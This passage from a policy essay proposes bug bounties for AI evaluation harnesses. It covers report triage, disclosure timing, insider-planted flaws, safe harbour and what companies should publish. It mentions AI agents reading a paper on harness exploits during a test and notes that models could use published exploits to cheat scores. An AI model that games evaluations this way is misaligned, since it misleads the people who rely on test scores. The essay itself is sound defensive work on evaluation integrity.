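Another reader described a security competition in which the judges reviewed hundreds of reports and accepted only a few. Requiring a demonstration helped less than one might expect, because AI-written reports came with AI-written simulations that were hard to follow. A harness bounty could handle this better, since every exploit has to run on the official copy. Suppose an automatic check cost $4,000 to build and rejected 97 of the 108 worthless reports before anybody read them. The check and the remaining triage would together cost about $11,000, roughly as much as triage with a deposit, and the check would not discourage anybody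 with a working exploit.

The same reader recommended the rules of Sherlock, a platform that pays hunters only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their reports are valid. Requiring two findings would be too strict for a bounty expected to produce 12 in total, but the 20% rule could work for hunters who send many reports. A company should probably start with invitations and the automatic check, and add a deposit only if it opens the bounty to everyone.

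### Exploits that teach models to cheat

Later models can train on a published exploit or look it up during a test, much as some of OpenAI's agents read the paper on ExploitGym. But if a company keeps every exploit secret, outsiders cannot confirm that it has described the flaws honestly.

OpenAI's biology bounty is among the more secretive. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* says the confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. That may be sensible for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it would be excessive for most grader bugs. Anthropic's security policy supports researchers' right to publish, but only after Anthropic gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it.

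A harness bounty could require the company to disclose immediately that a flaw existed, which scores it affected and by how much. The company would keep how to exploit the flaw confidential for up to 90 days while it repaired the harness. After that, the hunter could publish the method, leaving out private tasks and any details that would still help a model cheat on a test that other people use. The judge could show those details to other evaluators in confidence, so that someone besides the company could check them.

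### Hunters who wait and builders who cheat

A hunter who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting a flaw. Suppose an exploit is worth $5,000 now and will probably be worth $8,000 in two months. If the chance that someone else reports it first is 9%, about the rate of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox, waiting is worth $7,280 on average. Reporting at once pays more only if that chance is above 37.5%.

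OpenAI dealt with this well when it raised its security rewards in November. Pogorelec reported that it applied the new amounts to reports still under review and paid the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. A promise to do the same for every future increase, over a longer period, would remove most of the gain from waiting. A hunter could still save a second exploit until the company has repaired the first, which is another reason to have different people attack the repaired version.

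The people who build a harness could cheat by leaving a flaw for a friend to report. Anthropic's security bounty excludes compromises involving an insider. A harness bounty should bar current and recent staff, contractors and members of their households, and the judge should check who wrote the faulty code before paying a large reward. These rules will not catch a careful pair of friends, because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

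Changing what builders earn may work better. Prime Intellect pays its builders when they complete a task, which for established benchmarks means reproducing known scores. A benchmark can do that and still be easy to cheat. In its first two months, the company collected more than 400 evaluations and environments, and it counted just over 80 of them as reviewed. If a buyer held back $1,000 of a $5,000 fee until an environment had survived an attack, the builder would lose that money if the attack exposed a flaw. The builder could still come out ahead by leaving a flaw for a friend to report and sharing a larger bounty, so the amount held back should rise with the bounty.

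### Legal protection

Hunters need a safe harbour, which is a promise that the company will not take legal action against people who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise to anyone who, in its sole judgment, has made a good-faith effort to research and disclose a flaw. Researchers must also obey all applicable laws, and Anthropic cannot promise that another company or a prosecutor will not take legal action against them.

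Some of Anthropic's ordinary security rules would not suit a harness bounty. For example, researchers must not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. This limit protects customers, but a researcher testing a harness may need to run an exploit on every substitute task to show how much it affects the score. The rules should expressly allow this on the copy and nowhere else. The copy contains no customer data and is not connected to anything, so the company loses very little by allowing it.

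Hunters who use commercial AI models also risk being blocked or losing their accounts, because their requests may look like hacking or cheating to the model's supplier. A company that makes its own models can exempt approved hunters from these penalties, and should do so in writing. It should also get permission from the suppliers of any software or computers in the copy. HackerOne records ordinary safe harbour and AI safe harbour separately. In Anthropic's retired disclosure programme, the first is marked as present and the second is blank, so a researcher can't tell whether AI safe harbour applies.

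The independent judge could decide whether a hunter acted in good faith, with the company agreeing in advance to accept the decision. The company should not decide alone, because it may be tempted to call a hunter reckless after an embarrassing report.

### What the company must publish

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence unless outsiders know how hard people searched. Companies can disclose this, as Anthropic did when it reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, testing an early version of its classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model in another challenge. It also describes what each of the four teams that shared $55,000 achieved. Only one passed every level with a single universal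 jailbreak.

Those figures are much more informative than a count of awards and an average payout. A harness owner could go further, because a copy that runs on the company's machines can record each hunter's hours and attempts automatically. A complete notice, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The offer | One named version of the harness, eight weeks, top reward $20,000 |
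| The search | 30 people invited, 22 took part, 650 hours, 9,000 attempts |
| The reports | 120 received, 12 valid, two rejections under dispute |
| Payouts | $43,000 in rewards and $8,600 in bonuses |
| Repairs | 11 flaws repaired, one still open |
| The renewed attack | 80 hours, one new flaw affecting 2% of tasks |
| The score | 97% before the repairs, 91% after them |

A reader could calculate from this notice that the hunters earned an average of about $79 an hour, including bonuses, so skilled people probably had a reason to search seriously. The reader would also see the open flaw and the disputed rejections. As the critique of OpenAI's programme suggests, the company should add examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. These would help hunters avoid wasted work and let outsiders judge whether the company was fair.

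The judge should announce the bounty and record the exact version of the harness before anybody starts. Otherwise the company could quietly abandon a bounty that went badly, or repair the harness halfway through and present the result as a test of the original.

The corrected score matters most to people who relied on the old one. If the company has kept the models' submissions, it can grade them again with the repaired grader, unless the repair changed what a model could see or do during the test. In that case, the company has to run the test again. It should also correct the scores of earlier models tested with the same harness, since otherwise a new model may look worse than its predecessor only because it took a stricter test. If a score supported a decision to release a model, the company should state whether the corrected score would still have met the threshold.
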